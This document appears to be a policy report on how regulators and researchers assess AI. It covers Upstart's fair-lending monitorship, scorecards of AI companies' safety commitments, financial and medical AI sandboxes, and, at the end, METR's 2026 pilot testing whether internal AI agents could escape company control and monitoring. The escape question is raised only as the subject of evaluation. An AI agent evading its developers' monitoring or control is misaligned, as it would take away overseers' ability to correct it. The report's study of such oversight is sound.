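The size of the gain depends heavily on that hypothetical model. Suppose (with invented numbers) that it approved 400 of 1,000 applicants and Upstart's model approved 508, a gain of 27%. Compared with a better traditional model that approved 460, the gain would be about 10%. The bureau's post did not explain how Upstart set the approval cut-off for either model, so readers could not judge whether the comparison was fair.

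Upstart then announced that "according to the CFPB" its model approved 27% more borrowers than "traditional lending models". The announcement made the company's own figures appear to come from its regulator, and it presented a comparison with one hypothetical model as a comparison with lending models in general.

### What the independent monitor found

In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged more to applicants who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students than to otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but that December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor would choose the tests after consulting the parties.

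In the last of its four public reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, said it had found no quantitative evidence that individual variables acted as close substitutes for race, national origin, sex or age. Its method could not rule out substitutes that the model might create internally by combining variables.

The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often than white ones, by enough to call for further investigation. Relman Colfax pointed out in 2021 that this comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness and did not prove a violation. Upstart told National Mortgage News that such disparities were an industry-wide problem and that its model was among the fairest on the market.

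This finding can be consistent with the 2019 results, in which approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and Upstart found no disparities that required further analysis. Those gains were relative to a traditional model, whereas the monitor compared groups' approval rates with each other. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, while Upstart's approves 50% and 37.5%. Approvals have risen by a quarter in both groups, but Black applicants' approval rate is still 75% of white applicants'. The monitor would flag this disparity because it investigated any ratio below 90%.

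The monitor next looked for an alternative model that would reduce the disparity while still serving Upstart's business, and found one that it thought would probably have worked. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same search to later versions instead of adopting that alternative.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its test of whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, with a margin of error from 78 to 82, and a fairer alternative scores 79. The monitor would accept the alternative, because the existing model might well perform at 79 in practice. Upstart would measure the difference between the two models directly and reject the alternative if it could show that it was reliably one point worse.

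Upstart's method is better at detecting a small difference, while the monitor's is meant for judging whether the difference matters. The monitor found its alternative model almost indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default. However, Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, and the company argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy in both predictions. The monitor's estimates of the effect on business were mixed.

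The monitor acknowledged that a court could side with Upstart. It also warned that lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to match their existing model exactly on the chosen measure, because they have already optimised the existing model for that measure. Upstart offered its own technique, which it said could substantially reduce disparities, but Upstart and the other parties noted in their joint announcement that the monitor had not validated this claim.

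### Why the no-action letter ended

In November 2020, the CFPB gave Upstart a second no-action letter, which required the company to tell the bureau about significant changes to its model before making them. In April 2022, Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add a large number of variables. According to the CFPB, the bureau needed time to review them, and Upstart asked to end the letter so it could make the changes without waiting for approval. The bureau terminated the letter that June.

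A month before it terminated Upstart's no-action letter, the bureau said that its no-action letters and product sandbox "proved to be ineffective", Banking Dive reported. The termination order also addressed the risk that the public could misread the letter, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

The bureau announced publicly that Upstart had left and explained why. The monitoring continued until March 2024 because a separate agreement covered it.

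The monitor could check Upstart's model because the company gave it extensive data and the monitor chose its own tests and published its findings. But this depended on Upstart's consent. Mortgage lending data are public, so outsiders can look for disparities there without a lender's permission. The monitor and the parties, including Upstart, recommended making similar data available for other kinds of credit.

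## Scores of AI companies' public commitments

Researchers checking whether AI companies have kept their promises to governments rarely get the kind of access that Upstart gave its monitor. Most of them score the companies on what they have published, so a score depends both on what a company does and on how much of it the company discloses.

### From a pledge to a score

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The 16 companies made eight promises: to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

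The White House set no standard for deciding whether a company had kept its commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For the commitment on risks to society, for example, the four indicators are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

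The researchers checked 480 pairs of company and indicator, using only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. In the published version, Wang and colleagues report an average of 52%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored 0.

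Small differences between companies mean little. Two researchers separately scored every company-indicator pair and agreed on 76% of them, compared with about half expected by chance. On average, they disagreed on about seven of a company's 30 indicators and settled these in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI leads Anthropic, which scored 80%, by only one indicator. A single company can also shift an average noticeably. The 17% average for model weights counts Palantir as having no evidence, but the paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.

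Some points were easy to get. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produces audio or images, and received all four points for labelling such content. Without those points, Nvidia's score would fall from 50% to 42%. Meta's work with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

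The wording of the promises also made them easy to satisfy. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company could arguably comply with a "bug bounty" (a reward for reporting flaws) that excluded many flaws in its models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's bounty excluded model flaws altogether. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI the point for covering them, citing an OpenAI page from 2023, so a score of 1 can be as debatable as a 0.

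The scores also don't measure what the pledges achieved. The automated search covered actions from the start of 2023, about six months before anyone signed, so companies could earn points for things they had already done. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better, much as the companies that joined the EPA's 33/50 program were already cutting their releases faster than others.

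### What a zero can mean

As part of the promise on model weights, each company said it would establish "a robust insider threat detection program", which means a way of noticing an employee who tries to steal them. Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic had indicated that it had one, in its safety framework. The other companies scored zero for several different reasons:

- For OpenAI, the researchers found no evidence.
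- Google had given no clear indication that it used such a program for its Gemini models.
- Meta had stated an intention to detect insider threats but hadn't shown that it was doing so.
- IBM and Nvidia sell related security services to customers, but neither had clearly said that it protects its own models in this way.

Google's zero might mean that it has no such program, or that it has one and hasn't described it publicly. The second seems more likely for a company with decades of experience in guarding valuable software, but the score doesn't show which is true. For the same reason, an industry with good security could have the same average score as one with almost none. If 80% of companies run a program and one in ten of those publishes the fact, 8% of companies will score 1. The result is also 8% if only 10% of companies run a program and 80% of those publish the fact.

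Companies can have good reasons for keeping security work private. If a developer explained which file transfers set off an alarm, a dishonest employee would know which ones to avoid. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it, but they argue that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without harm. This is a convincing argument for disclosing that a program exists, which would help a thief very little. It is less convincing for disclosing details that would show whether the program works, which regulators need most. An evaluator could check those details with confidential access, but not from the public information that a scorecard relies on.

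A zero is much clearer evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish something, because a company can't publish in secret. The companies promised to report the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Only five of the 16 companies earned the point. Google, Amazon and Meta all described such tests for their main models without giving the results. A company could still argue that the promise didn't apply to a particular model, since the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already released.

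### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they would assess and reduce severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve have done so and names six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed in Seoul but appear in neither group. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a framework.

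Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, also scored the contents of the twelve frameworks. They based 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

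These figures are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. To see what was feasible, they combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 10% while another scored 20% and 60%. Their averages would be 45% and 40%, but a company that copied the better provision for each criterion would score 70%. The same calculation for the real frameworks gives 54%, three times the median.

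The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. A company that copied the best governance provisions would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Copying the best provisions for analysing risk would give a score of only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could borrow governance arrangements from banks or nuclear operators, but that good methods of measuring the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet.

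The 54% may overstate what a leading developer could easily promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. A company with less capable models can make strict promises more easily because it is less likely to have to act on them. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall and did especially well on governance, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

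Every company scored zero on one criterion because none had committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression. A developer could therefore allow only favorable reports to be published.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies had written. A company can set a precise threshold for danger and still set it too high, or promise an audit and choose a weak auditor. Their scores would not reveal either problem.

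### Changes in the indices over time

Two broader scorecards come out regularly, but their methods change as the companies do, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether companies are improving.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected the information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Companies published new information on about 17 indicators each, which explains much of the rise. In 2025, the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall partly reflects changes to the test and to the set of companies.

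Changes at individual companies are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Under the same new indicators, Amazon lost only two points and Anthropic five, so harder questions alone probably don't explain Meta's fall.

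The AI Safety Index covers safety practices as well as disclosure. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gathered public evidence on nine companies and sent them a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They used 37 indicators in six areas and chose how to weight them. Anthropic came first with a C+. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four received a lower grade, three received the same grade, and only Meta received a higher one.

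xAI's grade fell from D to F, and this was the first edition for which it had not returned the survey. Since returning the survey is one of the indicators, xAI's silence counted against it directly and also left the graders with less to go on. They had other reasons for a low grade, however, including finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it makes no attempt to score how well companies protect their model weights.

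The same company can look very different depending on the scorecard.

| Company | White House indicators met (end of 2024) | Safety framework score | AI Safety Index grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
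| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Google's 77% and 20% measure different things. The 77% is for publishing at least some evidence for most of what it promised the White House, while the 20% is for how its written policy compares with the standards of much older and more dangerous industries. The order of the companies is more informative than the percentages. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the top two places on every measure here, but Google is ahead of Meta on two and slightly behind on the third. Stelling and colleagues attribute Google's lower score on the third to its more discretionary wording and Meta's more detailed commitments on modelling and monitoring risks.

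### Promises rewritten as models improved

A promise to stop places no burden on a developer until it builds a model that meets the conditions for stopping. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks at any time, and three revisions in 2025 and 2026 weakened commitments that had become, or were likely to become, burdensome.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, it released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds. It did so without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its test results, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The final framework appeared in August without those thresholds.

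In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues compared both companies' old and new texts.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: contacting law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI: outside experts | Would test the safeguards | May receive unredacted versions of xAI's publications |
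| Google DeepMind: its argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" through testing and new threat models | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | For example, double the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind also loosened its framework by adding a provision that allows it to consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. But the Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

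Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at either company. The changes may have innocent explanations. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company may continue a practice it no longer promises in writing. Laws that penalise a developer for breaching its own framework may also lead its lawyers to prefer "may" to "will". But when a company drops a threshold a month after exceeding it and gives no reason, outsiders can't tell whether it found the threshold flawed or lowered its standards.

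Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it released a third version that removed its promise to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation of its reasons. Under the previous version, Anthropic could already lower its requirements if other developers went ahead without equivalent safeguards, because it reasoned that its own contribution to the risk "would be small" in that case.

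The argument for such an exception is that if a careful developer stops alone, the danger remains, because less careful ones carry on and gain influence over how the technology develops. But every developer can reason this way, and if each will pause only when the others do, none will pause first. A promise that holds regardless of what competitors do is one way to avoid this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the option of a pause but, according to the Future of Life Institute, only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms.

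Two months after the change, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, which was more cautious than its new text would lead one to expect. A weaker promise therefore doesn't always mean weaker precautions, although it gives the public less to hold the company to when precautions become more burdensome. Anthropic's leading score of 34% is also for the version it has since replaced.

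The retreat goes beyond these three revisions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Whether the scores reward publicity

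A developer with a low score could object that researchers are grading its communications rather than its practices, and there is some evidence for this. In the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports and spent more time discussing them with the researchers scored considerably higher. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, but met only 53% of the White House indicators. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices and a brief framework could score below a weaker company with a detailed one. The AI Safety Index also includes an indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy position and still test its models thoroughly.

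The companies promised to disclose the frameworks they agreed to in Seoul, but only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to disclose. It accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. On those seven alone, the average score rises to 64%. Anthropic has a perfect score, followed by Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia with 86% each. OpenAI, first on the full list, drops to a tie for sixth with 71%, partly because the researchers judged that its report on the model o1 did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively.

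For the other 23 indicators, the companies promised to act but not to show that they had. Wang and colleagues think it fair to judge them on public evidence anyway, because the commitments were public and the companies had spoken in favor of transparency. This is a good reason to expect disclosure, but a company that published nothing may still have kept its promise. A zero on one of these indicators should lower a reader's confidence that the company acted, and should lower it more if proof would have been easy to publish. For example, a zero is stronger evidence of inaction for a public course, which a company has good reason to advertise, than for monitoring its own engineers for theft, which it has less reason to publicize.

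Publication also does more for safety than the objection implies. Because xAI had promised in writing to share its results, outsiders could see that Grok 4's model card was missing. Because the draft was public, they could also see that its thresholds had disappeared. xAI would have avoided both criticisms if it had published nothing, and low scores for silence make that strategy less attractive. But scoring "will" above "may" also rewards a company for making a bold promise now and revising it later, unless the researchers keep checking.

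Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did about each commitment and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments with its actions. Such reports would remove many ambiguous zeros, but someone would still have to check the claims. Meta, for instance, said that publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations fulfilled its promise to share information. Wang and colleagues didn't count this because they took the promise to mean sharing information that wasn't already public.

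## Case reports from AI sandboxes run by regulators

A regulator that runs a sandbox can watch a product in use instead of relying on what its maker publishes, but it sees only the products that firms bring. So far, most of these have come from banks, start-ups and makers of medical software, and frontier developers have appeared mainly as suppliers.

### Prototypes and live products at the FCA

The FCA runs two AI programs for products at different stages. In one, the Supercharged Sandbox, firms use borrowed computing power to build early versions of a product and test them on synthetic data that imitates real financial records. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*, 132 firms applied for the first group, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the FCA accepted 22. For the second group, which ends in December 2026, it accepted 21 of 199 applicants, so the acceptance rate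 fell from 17% to 11%.

The first group of firms worked on problems such as personalising financial guidance, supporting vulnerable customers and detecting financial crime. The FCA's account lists these subjects and includes a video of the closing showcase, but it gives no test results, so readers can't tell which attempts failed.

Even the number of participants is slightly unclear. In January 2026 the FCA named 23 firms in the first group, but it now says it selected 22. It says the second group has 21 organisations but names only 19, or 20 if Amazon, the partner of a firm called Ubyx, is counted separately. Firms may have left or asked not to be named, or someone may have miscounted, and an outsider can't tell which.

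The other program, AI Live Testing, is for firms ready to use a system with real customers. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, the firm first discusses the system and its risks with the FCA and Advai, a London company that tests AI. The FCA and Advai then check whether the firm's planned tests address those risks. The firm runs the tests itself, and the parties assess the findings together. The FCA may ask for monitoring data, but it describes the program as exploratory and does not audit or certify the system.

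The FCA (2026) has named seven firms in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and eight in the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. The second group is testing systems that explain credit scores, make payments on a customer's behalf and look for money laundering, among other things. The pension provider Scottish Widows has had a place in both groups and in the Supercharged Sandbox.

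The FCA planned to publish an evaluation of AI Live Testing by the end of 2026, but has moved it to the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the public will know who took part and roughly what they tested, but not what went wrong.

### Candour without a safe harbour

Before AI Live Testing began, the FCA asked for comments on its plans and received 67 responses, 15 of them from firms it regulates. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) shows that some respondents worried about what would happen to the information they disclosed. They wanted the FCA to keep the program separate from its supervision. A few also asked for a safe harbour, under which a firm that shared its findings, including failures, would receive "proportionate regulatory comfort".

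The terms of reference include neither protection. The FCA promises to keep confidential information confidential and to seek approval before sharing it outside. It may also give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule. But while the Ohio pollution program promised to keep its visitors' findings from inspectors, nothing in the FCA's terms stops a supervisor from acting on what a firm reveals. A bank whose test reveals unfair treatment of some customers therefore has a reason to describe it cautiously. The bank also has reasons to be open, since the FCA admits only firms willing to share their findings and can end a firm's participation at any time.

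Respondents also repeatedly asked the FCA to publicise success stories. These might persuade hesitant firms to try AI, but publishing only successes would give other firms little idea of what to avoid. The FCA would also be selecting from cases that firms had already selected.

### What the FCA did with the findings

On October 19, 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice for financial firms that use AI. It draws on both AI programs, as well as ordinary supervision and conversations with industry. It appeared before the second group had finished testing.

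The guidance explains how existing rules apply to AI without adding new ones. Its main subjects are the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee had recommended at the start of the year that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, so the FCA would probably have published something even without the two programs. The programs may still have improved the examples, but readers can't judge by how much without knowing which examples came from a test and which from a routine inspection.

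### Pilots in Spain, British medicine and Singapore

Spain began its pilot before the EU had finished the AI Act. A royal decree of November 2023 invited firms to try out the requirements planned for high-risk systems, a category that includes software for hiring and for some medical uses. The government chose 12 systems in April 2025. That December, Spain's AI supervisory agency published 16 non-binding guides from the pilot, which explain how to meet each requirement, such as risk management or human oversight. The guides are useful to firms that must comply, but they are not a record of how well the 12 systems did.

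Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened its AI Airlock in 2024 and chose five technologies for the first phase. One of them, SmartGuideline, answers clinicians' questions from official medical guidelines. The difficulty was detecting answers that the model had made up. Lenus Stratify, which predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse, raised the question of how much explanation a doctor needs before relying on a prediction. A third product monitors other AI tools in hospitals for declines in performance. The MHRA took seven technologies into the second phase, including software that writes clinical notes.

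Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025) paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It offered testing experience but no relief from rules. The organisers' main advice to testers was to start from what could go wrong in the particular use, expect to create suitable test data, and sometimes examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. They also advised care when using one AI model to grade another.

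The three pilots covered different industries but ran into similar problems, because nobody has settled how to test many of the properties regulators care about. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for organising what regulators learn under the AI Act, notes that there are many measures of bias, robustness and accuracy but often no agreed pass mark. The right pass mark also depends on the use. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that detects objects with 99% accuracy, which might be good enough for a security camera but not for a driverless car that has to notice pedestrians.

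A case report with very few participants can show that it is hard to agree on how to test a product. If a capable firm and a willing regulator can't agree, other firms will probably have the same trouble, whatever the participants' reasons for joining the sandbox.

### Who applies

In November 2026 the FCA (2026) published figures on applicants to its original sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways. AI featured in 37% of applications, up from 31% in 2025, and 92% of the firms were using the services for the first time. Around 70% of sandbox applications came from firms no more than two years old.

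The FCA therefore hears about new ideas early, but it rarely sees the same firm twice, so it can learn little from these applications about how a firm's use of AI changes. The 37% is also a share of applicants, not of all financial firms. A 20-year-old lender that has gradually added AI to its credit decisions may have no new product to test and no reason to apply.

AI Live Testing fills part of this gap by admitting large banks, and its selection panel tries to make each group broadly representative of financial markets. But the panel can choose only among applicants, who must already have identified their system's risks, done some testing and thought about governance. Firms that have done none of this can't enter, though they may be the most likely to cause harm.

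The FCA is also looking at what happened to past participants in its original sandbox. Its preliminary research suggests that about 71% were still active in September 2026, but the FCA has not yet established how many still offer the product they tested.

### Frontier developers as suppliers

The FCA's lists for its two AI programs include no frontier developer as a tested party in its own right. The FCA announced that Anthropic supplies Claude models to the Supercharged Sandbox's second group. Nvidia provides computing infrastructure and software. Amazon comes closest to being a participant, through its partnership with Ubyx, but the FCA does not describe Amazon's role.

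Frontier developers could argue that they qualify for AI Live Testing, which is open to companies that provide AI models "material to financial services and markets", so the rules don't explain their absence. They may see little to gain from taking part, because a company that only sells models to banks generally doesn't need the FCA's permission to operate, as the banks do. Supplying a sandbox, by contrast, lets a developer show its tools to possible customers without having its own safety practices tested.

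A regulator can still learn something about a frontier model from a bank that uses it. If the bank's assistant gives a customer wrong advice about a pension, the fault might lie in the model, the bank's instructions to it, the documents it searched or the way staff checked its answers. The bank needs information from the supplier to find the cause, but respondents to the FCA's consultation complained that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error. They also said that suppliers update large models continuously without users being able to see the changes. A good test result may therefore not apply to the version customers use a few months later.

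Singapore's arrangement had a similar limit, because it tested applications rather than the underlying models. Europe may involve the model developers more directly. According to Landa-Oregi and colleagues, the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for a separate sandbox for general-purpose AI systems. Entry will also be voluntary, although the EU places some legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

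### The European terms of entry

Buscemi and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the deadline for opening the AI Act's national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2, 2027. Each national authority must publish an annual report, or a summary of it, starting a year after its sandbox opens. If a country opens its sandbox at the deadline, its first report will not appear until August 2028.

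Article 57 of the Act, which sets the main terms, protects participants from some penalties, but they must still follow the rules. A firm agrees a testing plan with the national authority. If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaching the Act. Nor can it be fined under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for those laws helped to supervise the test and gave guidance on them. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and what the participants learned.

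These terms affect two separate decisions, whether to enter and how much to reveal once inside.

| Term | Effect on entry | Effect on candour |
|---|---|---|
| No fines for a firm that follows the plan and guidance in good faith | Attracts firms that are unsure whether they comply | Makes it safer to admit a breach that can be fixed |
| The firm stays liable for harm to other people | Deters tests that might injure someone | Gives lawyers a reason to keep known dangers out of writing |
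| The authority can stop a test if it can't reduce a serious risk | Deters the most dangerous products | Discourages admitting a danger that has no remedy |
| Officials who later check the product must count the exit report in its favor | Attracts firms that expect a good report | Encourages firms to show problems they have solved |
| The Commission and the European AI Board can read the exit report only if the firm agrees | Reassures firms with trade secrets | Protects candour with the national authority, but bad news may stop there |
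| The public can read it only if the firm and the authority both agree | Reassures firms that fear embarrassment | Makes published reports a doubly selected group |

The value of protection from fines depends on enforcement outside the sandbox. Suppose a firm suspects that its hiring software breaks the Act, and that being caught would cost it €2 million. If it stays out of the sandbox and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected cost is €200,000. If it enters, the authority would almost certainly find the breach but would not fine the firm. Repairs and delays would cost €150,000, so the firm should enter. If the chance of being caught outside is only 5%, the expected cost of staying out falls to €100,000, and the firm should stay out. A sandbox with generous terms can therefore fail to attract firms with problems if those problems are unlikely to be caught outside it.

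Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that the sandbox's terms are generous enough to attract firms. Firms may worry about confidentiality, and the authority can't relax the Act's requirements during the test. Completing the sandbox doesn't give a firm the presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that its product meets the rules, but following official technical standards does. If those standards are clear and cheap to follow, the sandbox may attract mainly products that fit them badly. Such products would help reveal gaps in the standards, but they would be a poor guide to AI products in general.

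Ahern also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which firms choose the country whose sandbox suits them best. Landa-Oregi and colleagues report that the European Parliament has raised a similar concern, and they add that some national authorities have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI. A firm might tell such an authority everything and still get a favorable exit report because nobody there noticed a problem with its product. If firms with weak products sought out those authorities, the countries with the least demanding sandboxes could appear to have the best results.

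### Guidance or waivers

The proposed SANDBOX Act in the United States would go much further than the European terms by letting companies escape some rules altogether. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025. A company could ask the government to waive or modify a federal regulation that obstructed its AI product. It would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would reduce them. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the program and could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

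Cruz argues that rules written before modern AI hold back useful products. Another reason to waive rules is to learn what effect they have. A sandbox that only gives guidance can show that a rule is confusing or expensive, but not what would happen without it, because everyone still has to obey it. If a rule requires a person to approve every decision a piece of software makes, the only direct way to learn whether the approvals prevent mistakes is to let some firms operate without them and compare the results. Waivers would also attract companies whose products can't comply with current law. Regulators that offer only guidance seldom meet these companies.

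Opponents, including the consumer group Public Citizen, object that the public would become test subjects for products that break existing protections. Companies would choose which rules to challenge, so they would mostly target the rules that cost them most, some of which are expensive because they prevent serious harm. A White House office that wants the program to grow might also overrule an agency that understands the danger better. A company that depends on a waiver has a strong reason to play down anything that might end it.

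The argument from evidence is good, but it supports a narrower program than the one in the bill. A useful experiment would need similar firms that still followed the rule, measures of harm chosen in advance and an end date. A ten-year waiver is closer to an exemption than an experiment. The FCA's approach lies between the two, because it can waive its own rules for a test but mostly offers firms advice. The FCA also makes the decision itself and would have to deal with any harm that followed.

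### Finding a problem and measuring how common it is

A small sandbox is much better at discovering a type of failure than at measuring how common it is. Suppose 10% of AI systems in finance have a particular fault, and a regulator tests 15 systems, the number of places in AI Live Testing so far. If the 15 were a random sample and the test never missed the fault, the regulator would have a 79% chance of finding it at least once. It could then warn every firm to look for it.

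If the regulator finds the fault in two of the 15 systems, the best estimate of the share of firms with the fault is 13%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Even if it found the fault in none of them, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

Failure rates in the FCA's two programs are probably biased in opposite directions, because neither program admits a random sample of firms. AI Live Testing admits firms that have already tested their systems and thought about the risks, so failures there should be rarer than in the industry as a whole. The Supercharged Sandbox admits unfinished products from firms that need help, so failures there should be more common than among products on sale. Combining the two groups would not reliably cancel the biases, because nobody knows how large either one is.

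Buscemi and colleagues recommend that regulators set objectives in advance, keep negative results and report evidence in comparable forms. If regulators recorded how many systems each sandbox tested for a given fault and how many failed, readers could at least combine the results of similar tests.

To estimate how common a failure is, a regulator has to look at firms that did not volunteer. The FCA seems to have done so. It has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and lawyers expect it to act on them, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Its two AI programs have had only 58 places in total, so it must have found most of those companies some other way. But outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from this count unless the FCA also discloses how many companies it examined and how it chose them.

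## Case reports from outside testing inside frontier AI companies

Frontier developers have mostly entered regulators' sandboxes as suppliers, but several have let outsiders examine their unreleased models and internal records. The non-profit evaluator METR ran the broadest exercise so far, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could escape the control of the companies that use them internally.

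### From internal models to a public report

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable model or models at the time, including their raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.

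METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote one public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and their comments led to minor edits, but they had no right to approve the text. Some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right. In the pilot, a company could therefore stop METR from describing a confidential incident, but not from publishing a general conclusion based partly on that incident.

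The pilot assessed companies rather than products. Developers usually publish safety results when they release a model, so the public may learn nothing about a model that staff have been using for months.

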